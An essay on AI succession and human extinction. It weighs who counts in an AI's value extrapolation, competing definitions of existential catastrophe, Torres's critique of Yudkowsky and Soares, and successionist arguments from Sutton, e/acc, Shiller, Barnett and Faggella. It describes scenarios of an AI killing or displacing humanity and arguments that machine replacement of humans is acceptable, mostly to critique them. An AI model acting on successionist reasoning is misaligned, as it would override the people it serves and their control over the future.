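The successor needs only 16 digital minds to get the most first choices, 26 to win the Borda count, and 51 to beat both other options head to head. To gain votes, a human faction would have to persuade people, or raise children and wait for them to grow up. A digital faction, or a company that owned enough computers, could make the extra voters in an afternoon, and could train them to vote as it wished.

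Giving each digital mind half a vote would only slow this down. A hundred of them would bring the successor level with merging at 75 votes each, and two more copies would put it ahead. Giving all digital minds a fixed total of votes, however many there are, would be safer. If they had 20 votes between them, the original circle would return. But someone would have to choose the number 20, and a mind that had lived apart from its copies for years could fairly object to sharing votes with strangers.

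Excluding digital minds altogether risks the outcome in Yudkowsky's own example, where a majority lets people torture minds that have no vote. Equal votes are dangerous because digital minds can be copied, but the copies' suffering matters no less for that. A law could protect every digital mind from cruelty without letting their numbers decide who governs. This would not satisfy those who think the machines' judgement may be better than ours.

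A commenter on Arbital's page lists alternatives to giving every living human an equal vote. Votes could also go to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, to every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or to people in proportion to their current influence. The commenter argues that equal votes would take power away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator working on AI, who might then resist. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend counting all living humans because it is the most obvious rule for people who disagree to settle on, though they don't present it as an ideal.

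### Animals

Animals raise the same difficulty, apart from the problem of copying. Yudkowsky would have let humanity's extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees get citizenship. Arbital defends leaving animals out at the start. If people who knew more would want to include them, the AI will find that out and do so, whereas wrongly including them at the start might be permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be horrible. Nobody knows what a wasp would want if it were a thousand times cleverer, and people would regret giving it a vote if it wanted to rule over other suffering animals.

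Arbital predicts that animals would do well anyway, because few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could supply everything else they wanted. A small minority who cared strongly could then protect them. This is plausible for factory farming but less clear for wild animals, since some people who care about them would want to end predation and others would want to leave nature as it is.

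Arbital's other argument for leaving animals out is political. Animals aren't paying for the project and can't withdraw their support if it excludes them. But babies and uncontacted tribes can't either, and the scheme includes them. Arbital's reasons for including them are that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that ignoring them would be unkind, and that their relatives might object. The first two reasons also apply to chimpanzees, and the third would apply to a dog if its owner counted as a relative.

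A better reason for treating animals differently is that caring about a creature's welfare doesn't require doing what it wants. Parents look after a baby's interests without letting it make the decisions. Gabriel's fifth target, interests, could therefore cover animals, and so could Soares and Fallenstein's "human interests", which they widened in a footnote to those of sentient beings. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they care only about their own species and say they could love the strange minds that humanity may build or meet in space.

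Under their plan, though, such minds would count only as far as humans cared about them, or would come to care if they knew more. Someone who thinks a being's suffering matters whether or not any human cares about it will want its interests built into the AI from the start. The builders would then have to decide which beings can suffer, and how much each counts, before the AI could help them find out.

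## What counts as human survival

Most people who work on AI safety want to prevent human extinction, but they don't all mean that *Homo sapiens* should last. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" for our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants belong to another species or aren't biological. If such descendants outlived everyone now on Earth, humanity would have survived by this definition.

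Nick Bostrom's usage is broader still. In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, and Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth. If people gradually became posthuman, or built machines with very good lives and then died out, intelligent life from Earth would continue with excellent prospects. Under this definition, that would not be an existential catastrophe, and it may even be the kind of success Bostrom hopes to protect.

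Taken literally, the first half of the definition would also count an AI that killed everyone as survival, because the AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. If it turned the planet into paperclips, that would still be an existential catastrophe under the second half, because paperclips are not a desirable development. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "desirable", and people who disagree about whose values count will also disagree about what is desirable.

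The second half also covers some futures in which nobody dies early. One of Bostrom's examples is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has almost all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have. People might live pleasantly with the technology of 2026 for a million years, and Bostrom would count this as a failure because they would miss most of what they could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord tentatively makes a similar point about keeping humanity unchanged forever. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a 2024 Truthdig essay by Émile Torres, quotes his warning that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

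Under Bostrom's definition, a halt to AI development can be an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. If governments stopped development for fifty years and then resumed it, humanity would lose little of its long-run potential. But Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach its full potential, the ban that Torres regards as saving humanity would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

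### Terminal and final extinction

Another Torres essay, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, distinguishes terminal from final extinction, which makes these disagreements easier to describe. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction happens when it dies out and leaves none. *Homo erectus* died out, but we are probably its descendants, so it underwent the equivalent of terminal but not final extinction.

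The table applies both terms, and Bostrom's definition, to five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and nothing is left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone, but happy machines remain | Yes | No, if the machines count as successors | Depends on how good the machines' future can be |
| Everyone uploads by choice | Yes, if an uploaded mind is not *Homo sapiens* | No, if the uploads count as successors | No, if the uploads are conscious and their future is good |
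| Humans dwindle while posthumans flourish | Yes, once the last human dies | No | No |
| Humans survive without further development | No, while they last | No, while they last | Yes |

In the second outcome, an AI kills eight billion people, but this may not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. He could still call it an atrocity, but the definition covers threats to the whole future, and a terrible event can leave most of the future intact. The last outcome meets the definition even though nobody is harmed. A politician who promises to prevent "existential catastrophe" and a voter who takes that to mean "everyone dying" could agree about the first outcome but little else.

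In the third outcome, everyone uploads and *Homo sapiens* is gone. Whether the people survive depends on whether uploading preserves them. They survive if the person who goes to the clinic is the one who wakes up inside the computer. If the process instead destroys that person and starts a copy with the same memories, everyone has died.

The phrase "while they last" in the last row matters as well, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If humans never learned to leave, they would then undergo final extinction. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* quotes Torres's answer that technology is far more likely to kill us long before then than to save us.

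### Three views of why extinction would be bad

Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows, a distinction like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres sorts the main views by their position on Being Extinct.

According to equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about, since nobody would be left afterwards to miss humanity. On these views, if everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of the species would not be bad at all.

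On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Part of the loss may be happiness. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined humanity lasting another ten million years, with a steady population of about five billion and lifetimes of 100 years, which comes to 500 trillion people. Bostrom's estimate for minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe is at least 10^58. Other philosophers care less about the numbers. Samuel Scheffler, for example, mentions the loss of singing, friendship and jokes.

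Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most of them reject violence. The philosopher David Benatar accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". Pro-extinctionists also don't have to think that extinction would be good. Simon Knutsson thinks an empty world is the best possible one but would not call it good.

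Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On all three views, with a few fanatical exceptions, it gets worse with every death until the last. After that, the equivalence theorist says it gets no worse, the further-loss theorist says it suddenly gets much worse, and the pro-extinctionist says it starts to improve. Derek Parfit, who did most to popularise the further-loss view, thought the difference between peace and the death of 99% of humanity was much smaller than the difference between the death of 99% and the death of 100%.

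Suppose an AI with no moral value of its own causes human extinction. If it attacks with drones and engineered diseases, all three camps condemn the killing, though pro-extinctionists think the world is better off afterward. If it instead persuades everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, the last human might die about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists have no complaint about this, pro-extinctionists welcome the outcome, and further-loss theorists see an enormous tragedy. If the AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists are divided, because some agree with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies, and others think it plainly does.

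A slow catastrophe could also be worse for the people in it than an ordinary disaster of the same size. In hard times people comfort one another by saying it's not the end of the world, but the last generation couldn't truthfully say that.

Further-loss theorists would disagree if the AI were conscious and happy. Someone who only wants as much happiness as possible might conclude that the machines more than make up for the loss, and so may care only about final extinction. Someone who shares Scheffler's attachment to human singing and jokes would not, unless the machines carried these on, and so has a reason to fear terminal extinction too.

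Torres is mainly an equivalence theorist, with some sympathy for the other views, which is awkward for a fierce critic of replacement. If people freely had fewer children while machines took over, as in the story of the peaceful successor, an equivalence theorist would have no reason to regret humanity's end. To object, Torres has to argue that the process would be coercive or cruel, or that the loss of the species matters in itself. In Truthdig, Torres urges readers to value the species "as an end in itself", which is a further-loss view.

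A forum post, *Unpicking Extinction*, recommends delaying extinction by default, because extinction is irreversible and a later generation will have more options if it still exists. That is sensible advice for anyone undecided between the first two views. A convinced pro-extinctionist would reply that waiting allows more suffering in the meantime.

#### Vilaça's reply

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça 2026), a response to Torres in the same bioethics journal, first criticizes Torres's scholarship. Torres had written that bioethicists have not adequately examined the subject and that philosophers lack a robust framework for it. Vilaça searched Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework", got 259 results, and asks how Torres can dismiss a literature without reviewing it. The count proves little, since a paper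 can contain both phrases without discussing why extinction is bad. But Torres did make a sweeping claim with little support, and Torres's article represents transhumanists mainly through two works by Bostrom.

Vilaça also finds it unclear why these three views should be the main ones. Torres could answer that Being Extinct is either worse than continuing to exist, better, or neither, so the three views cover every position except the view that the two states can't be compared.

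The next complaint is that Torres, in asking readers to "imagine" a superintelligence with godlike powers, may have fallen for what Nicholas Agar and Vilaça call a "charismatic" threat, one that attracts more worry than the evidence justifies. This is a fair warning about how to divide our attention among dangers, but it doesn't affect the argument much, because Torres doubts that such an AI is coming and only asks how bad the result would be if it came.

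Vilaça is most persuasive about the word "eugenics". Torres had said that a 2024 paper by Andrea Lavazza and Vilaça explored a kind of "digital eugenics". In that paper, Lavazza and Vilaça imagine that human extinction is already certain and close, and argue that making silicon-based successors to carry on some of what is valuable about us would be better than doing nothing. In Torres's own terms, they take terminal extinction as given, without favouring it, and try to prevent final extinction.

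### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Torres's most serious accusation concerns Yudkowsky and Soares and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Truthdig, they care only about final extinction. On this reading, they want our species to last long enough to produce posthumans, whom they would count as "humanity", and they don't much care what happens to us afterwards. *Homo sapiens* would then disappear whether their plans failed or succeeded.

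The evidence comes largely from Yudkowsky's interviews. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about replacement by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." The quote is probably from MLST's podcast *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which lists a section on "Existential Risk and Species Succession" about twenty minutes in, followed by one on consciousness and the preservation of value. In that context, the remark seems to be about which successors would be worth having, and it suggests that Yudkowsky has no objection in principle to a worthy one.

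Yudkowsky went further when speaking with Daniel Faggella, who advocates a "worthy successor". Truthdig reports him saying that he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get godlike superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. The remark probably comes from The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview for Faggella's podcast, dated 24 January 2025.

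Yudkowsky's answer assumes that the sacrifice is the only way, that it would work, and that the successors would be good ones. He also said that this is not "the trade-off we are faced with". Truthdig reports that denial but adds that he would, in Torres's word, "happily" make the trade if it were. A person can think a sacrifice would be right in an imaginary case and still find it dreadful. But the answer remains striking, because many people would refuse the bargain even on those terms.

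Torres has better evidence in a third conversation, where Yudkowsky described a future he hopes for. He wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once "transhuman" ones were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He saw a case for letting people who already exist choose eternal youth without improving their brains. If everyone acted on both ideas, nobody would be killed, but no more ordinary humans would be born, and *Homo sapiens* would last only as long as its final, very long-lived generation.

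In the same conversation he pictured "beings of light" having fun in computers powered by the Sun. He said there was perhaps enough "real sentiment" in people to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the whole planet as a park. Truthdig repeats the words about clearing the Earth in large type but omits the mention of sentiment. In full, the remark seems to be about sparing the Earth for sentimental reasons instead of using it as raw material. The remark leaves unclear where the humans would go and whether they could refuse.

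#### What they say they want

Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, according to its communications strategy (MIRI 2024). In the first footnote, it adds that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build them, but only after learning how to do so safely.

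The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats this. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they both "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". On another page, they call the wiping out of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" and compare anyone who would kill the people standing in the way of a grand vision to a supervillain. They expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave most of the universe lifeless, which would be bad both for humans and for any nicer minds that might have come later. They think backing off now would protect both, so they see no need to choose between them.

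Their preferred future is one where "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside strange new civilisations. They also think it would be dystopian to lock the future into the values of twenty-first-century humans. Neither statement implies that *Homo sapiens* will survive. The words in brackets allow for a future in which posthuman descendants have entirely replaced us, and a critic could reasonably ask whether they would object to that.

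So Torres is right that they have not committed to preventing terminal extinction, but wrong to conclude that they don't care whether our species goes extinct. They care very much whether an AI kills humans, but they leave open whether it would matter if those humans' descendants gradually became something else.

The accusation that they hide all this is weaker, since Truthdig itself draws on the MIRI footnote. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a hostile review of the book, cites another footnote in the book itself, which says that life from Earth "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". That footnote includes superhuman minds in the hope, and warns against committing suicide by trying to build them next year. MIRI planned from the start to pair a short book for the public with an online reference for the complications,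 and Yudkowsky and Soares say the subject didn't seem important to the book's main argument. That may be true of the argument for stopping now, but a reader who takes the title to mean "never build it" has some reason to feel misled on learning from a footnote that it means "not yet".

#### Would posthumans leave room for us?

The charge also rests on Torres's belief that posthumans would have no use for ordinary people. The 2024 essay predicts that ordinary people would end up in pens, become pets, or disappear.

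Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, rejects this as bad biology. New forms of life often evolve without replacing the old ones. Simple cells without a nucleus didn't die out when complex cells evolved, and they found more places to live. Mammals spread and diversified after the age of the dinosaurs, but so did birds. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humanity necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

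These examples show that successors need not eliminate their predecessors, but they are less reassuring about whether posthumans would eliminate us. Bacteria survive partly because they live in ways that larger creatures can't. Posthumans might want the same land, energy and minerals as we do, and the more relevant precedent may be our own genus, in which every species but ours has disappeared. Laws and sympathy could still protect people, but only if those who build the posthumans want ordinary humans to last, and Yudkowsky's remark about children makes it doubtful that he does.

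### The TESCREAL label

Torres places Yudkowsky and Soares in a larger family. In 2023, as Jacobin (2025) recounts, Torres and Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a group of ideologies that they consider influential in Silicon Valley. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the belief that people should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind
- singularitarianism, the expectation that humans will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
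- cosmism, which Brennan calls a near-synonym of extropianism
- rationalism, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

They share a "techno-utopian vision" in which people re-engineer themselves into a new species and spread beyond Earth, Torres told the journalist Doug Henwood in an interview that ZNetwork republished.

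Brennan, a critic of the label, agrees it describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan says a medieval peasant would notice similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats, who both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Someone who knows nothing about transhumanism will find either Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's case hard to follow.

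Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may take the danger from AI seriously without wanting to become posthuman. Vilaça calls this the fallacy of composition, which attributes to a whole group what is true only of some of its members. The mistake matters a lot for the question of survival, because the members of the "bundle" could judge the outcomes in the table quite differently.

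Brennan also thinks that Torres makes too much of thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get specks of dust in their eyes. Philosophers of every kind debate repugnant cases, and nobody will ever face that one. Brennan grants that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. But Brennan argues that they mostly stop well short of the extreme conclusions, and that funders such as Open Philanthropy have supported both help for people alive today and work on the distant future.

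Brennan says that Torres and the longtermists disagree about priorities because they disagree about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Anyone who accepted both figures would worry more about AI. But Brennan goes too far in adding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Given a choice between preventing a plague that would certainly kill half of humanity and removing a 1% chance of something that would kill everyone, an equivalence theorist would stop the plague, because its expected death toll is fifty times higher. Someone who thinks that 10^58 future lives are at stake would remove the 1% risk, even if the two agreed on every fact.

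Brennan's last objection is to Torres's alternative, a call for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan answers that about half of all children once died before 15, whereas 96% now survive, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on the control of nature that Torres wants to give up. This is a strong reply to anyone who would stop all technology, but the TESCREAL label could be accurate even if Torres is wrong about medicine. Brennan concludes that Torres, who also cares about future people, disagrees with the TESCREALists only over what utopia should look like, but the two sides also disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* would survive the attempt to build the TESCREALists' utopia.

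## The case for a posthuman successor

Successionists agree that AI may rightly replace humanity, but for very different reasons. Some appeal to evolution and others to physics. Some think that machines could live much better lives than we do, or could reach kinds of value that we can't. One of these arguments could fail without the others failing, and they don't all justify replacement by the same kinds of machine.

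### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be our offspring. Truthdig quotes him as saying that our genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" after a four-billion-year arms race, because the AIs people create will take over. He called the result "post-biological life" and welcomed it.

Richard Sutton has set out the steps more fully. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or humans augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed us, for four reasons:

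1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first premise is too weak for his argument, because governments can agree to forbid one thing without sharing a view of how to run the world. Most have agreed to ban biological weapons, for instance, although some have cheated. The fourth premise is more plausible for large differences in intelligence than for small ones. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people in a country seldom govern it, because power also depends on money, armies and votes.

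All four premises are predictions, so they can't show that succession would be good. Patel accepted all four and pointed out that succession could still take many forms. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it altogether would be pointless, but people would still have reasons to care when it happens and what kind of machine takes over.

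Sutton uses a history of the universe to argue that people should be proud of the future he predicts. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designed mind can understand its own workings and change them. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

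Today's AI fits this history badly, because developers still don't understand the minds they make. More importantly, later stages aren't always better. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants in present conditions. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes, and tapeworms their guts. Moravec's arms race has no finishing line either, and winning it shows only that a creature is good at competing.

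Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to see AIs as our children and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is not reason enough to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Paul Christiano has questioned the comparison with children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

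Sutton's answer is partly about humility. Most people have never had a say over nuclear weapons or the governments that hold them. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, and better to work on personal goals, such as those involving one's family. He also finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is more willing than most to accept change. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

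By the end of the conversation, Sutton had added the condition that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because it can't be inevitable if people are free to refuse it.

### The will of the universe

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, gave effective accelerationism a theory of physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

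1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and can copy themselves. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless).
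3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all examples of this process.
4. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and intelligence has to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" by helping the process to go faster.

The second step claims more than the physics behind it supports. The notes derive it from theorems by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks's theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces σ units of entropy, it is e^σ times as likely as its reverse, or about 22,000 times as likely when σ = 10. The theorem helps explain why a dropped egg never reassembles itself, but it doesn't show whether a city of machines is more likely than a forest. England's work does compare different outcomes, but their likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. *The predictive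 power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, calls the idea "somewhat memetically sticky", meaning that it spreads easily between people.

Turning energy into entropy is not a sign of value either. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as our whole civilisation uses, though nobody is there. If dissipation were the goal, setting fire to the world's oil would be better than using it to run hospitals for a century.

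A reader commenting under the notes uses an analogy to show why facts about the universe don't by themselves create a duty. A doctor says he could treat your mother's cancer, but that the universe wants her nutrients back for younger living things. He then explains the nitrogen cycle. Even if everything he says about nitrogen is true, it gives him no reason to let her die. And if the universe did favor thinking machines so strongly, an online movement to promote them would hardly be needed.

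Verdon and bayeslord answer people who would rather keep things as they are by arguing that if every species in our ancestry had been able to prevent the next one, we would never have existed. That is true, and we are glad to exist. But any successor could make the same argument, including a machine that had turned the Earth into paperclips and was glad it had. The argument therefore doesn't show whether *Homo erectus* should have stepped aside.

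They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much its members vary in fitness. From this they infer that competition among many companies will work better than control from above. But "fitness" here means leaving more descendants, which is not a measure of moral worth. The theorem also gives no reason to replace humanity, since a galaxy with both people and machines has more variety than one with machines alone.

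Critics often accuse e/acc of not caring whether the successors are conscious, but the notes do address this. They treat consciousness as something that appears once intelligence becomes large and complex enough. They also predict that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence for this. If consciousness uses energy and time without improving performance, the unconscious intelligences would outcompete the conscious ones.

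### Better lives than ours

An argument from welfare avoids most of these difficulties, because it begins with a claim about what people ought to do. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, reasons like this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity to fall in love.
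2. It will be fairly easy to build them without our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they could support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings.
5. So once such beings are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

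The third premise raises most of the philosophical questions. Suppose we burn cheap coal for a century. That would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later live in the heat would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, burning the coal has not made any of them worse off. Yet most people think it would still be wrong to burn it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

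Shiller argues that anyone who condemns the choice in the coal example should also accept the third premise. The usual view that harming people is worse than failing to help them does not apply when each choice would bring different people into existence, because neither choice harms or helps anyone in particular. The comparison is then only between a better future and a worse one. If it is wrong to choose the worse future for a small gain, it is hard to see why we have no reason to make a small sacrifice for the better one.

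A critic could reply that the people in the heat have a complaint because they lack safe homes and enough water, which everyone is owed, and not because a different population would have been happier. On that view, we owe future people a decent life but don't have to replace them with others who would enjoy theirs more. Shiller also argues that if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything, because almost any policy does some harm in the distant future. This shows that benefits must count for something, but they might be enough to justify a new railway without being enough to justify our extinction.

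Shiller's proposal is gentler than its title suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. Humanity would either have artificial children in place of natural ones or shrink a little with each generation, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't even say that we would be doing wrong if we refused, only that stepping aside is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". (In a footnote he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all other animal life on Earth as well, to put an end to suffering in nature.)

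He answers three objections:

- Imperfection may make life richer, since there is no triumph without a risk of failure. Shiller replies that we could build artificial beings with just the right amount of imperfection, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us that amount by luck. Nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later.
- We might improve humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would still need a lot of food and space.
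- Humans add to the world's diversity. He expects artificial beings to vary far more than we do, and allows that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

If small communities of humans survive, as that last concession allows, the species does not go extinct, and the dispute is only about how much of the world they should have.

The ban on force may do the same. Suppose 99% of people agree to have no natural children and the other 1%, about 80 million people, keep having them. If their numbers grow by 1% a year, there will be eight billion humans again in about 460 years. Voluntary extinction would therefore require persuading practically everyone, including each new generation. A government that wanted the resources for the machines would be tempted to apply pressure, which Shiller forbids.

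However, if the machines' future is good enough, total welfare will be higher even if the change begins with a massacre. Shiller's limits must therefore rest on something other than total welfare, and he says that a right to decide whether to have children might permit us to refuse the change. If such a right can outweigh so large a gain, his opponents can propose other considerations that might outweigh it too.

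He also assumes that we would lose little. A couple may love their artificial children, but many people care about their language, religion or family name partly because they expect others to carry it on. They might feel the loss even if nobody hurt them. The artificial children could carry these things on too, but whether they wanted to would depend on the values their makers had given them, which is the alignment problem again.

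Shiller admits that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks doubt about machine consciousness is a very reasonable ground for rejecting the argument, but a precarious one for anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent, because a better theory of the mind could remove the doubt.

### If the machines might not be conscious

That doubt greatly affects the expected value of a machine future. Suppose a human future is worth 100 points, and a machine future on the same resources is worth 300 if the machines are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If the chance that they are conscious is p, the machine future has an expected value of 300p, which is higher than the human future's 100 only if p is more than one in three.

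This assumes that conscious machines would be happy. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that they would be miserable to the same degree, making their future worth −300. A future with conscious machines is then worth 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 300 = 120 on average, and the chance that the machines are conscious must be above 83% for replacement to have the higher expected value.

| Chance that the machines are conscious | Human future | Machine future, if conscious machines are sure to be happy | Machine future, with a 30% risk of misery |
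|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 270 | 108 |

A successionist can avoid the problem by assuming a larger benefit. If conscious machines would produce a million times as much welfare as we could, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the machines are conscious would be enough to favor succession, ignoring the risk of misery. But the same reasoning would favor replacing humanity whenever someone promised a large enough benefit, however weak the evidence for it. The table also leaves out the value of waiting, which might let people learn more about consciousness before they decide.

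Some philosophers think unconscious machines could have lives of some value, because knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good even if nobody feels anything. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's paper about artificial heirs for a doomed humanity, argues that this is hard to believe. Few people would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote a great novel in their sleep. Unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could advance every art and science further than ever before, but no one would be there to notice. The commentary concludes that the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

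#### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who defended trade between humans and AIs, turns the question around and asks whether alignment makes consciousness any more likely. His argument is addressed to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare:

1. Welfare counts equally, whoever has it.
2. Unaligned AIs would satisfy their own preferences, as aligned AIs would satisfy ours.
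3. There is no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones, or less inclined to create other conscious beings.
4. So, for a total utilitarian, work on aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral.

An odd goal doesn't rule out a worthwhile life. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a man's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, as long as both get pleasure from having their desire met. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses are probably conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Several leading theories explain consciousness by the way a mind handles information, which a computer could copy.

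People who favour alignment can reply that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and that aligned AIs would help them do it. Barnett thinks such people are too few to matter. Most humans want comfort for themselves and their families, and many would protect wild places that a utilitarian might prefer to cover with computers running happy minds. If companies build conscious AIs in an aligned future, he expects them to do so because such AIs are cheaper or work better, and those reasons would apply equally in an unaligned future.

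In the table's terms, Barnett's point is that p appears on both sides. If an aligned future also consists mostly of AIs, with the same chance of being conscious, then p mostly cancels out. That is a good argument against utilitarians who treat every future without humans as empty, but a weaker one against the worry about misery. People who keep control of their AIs can find out whether the AIs are suffering and do something about it, whereas nobody could make an unaligned civilisation do so. Even people who keep control may not bother, as the meat industry shows.

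One reader told Barnett that utilitarians should support alignment anyway, because humans with aligned AI could later decide to hand the universe to other minds. Barnett answered that keeping this option open is valuable only to someone who trusts humanity to choose well.

Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and he is not arguing for replacement. He supports alignment work because it would protect those people, and he opposes long delays to AI because he expects AI to cure their diseases and make them richer.

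### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur, cares less about how happy the successor is than about what it could discover. His argument has four parts:

1. Most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and human minds can reach only a little of it.
2. A posthuman mind could reach far more, if it is conscious and has what Faggella calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience.
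3. The moral aim of advanced AI should therefore be to create a being of such wisdom and ability that people would "gladly prefer" to leave the future of life to it and not to humanity, according to an article from the magazine Wired that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints.
4. An AI that served humans forever as a tool would fall short of this.

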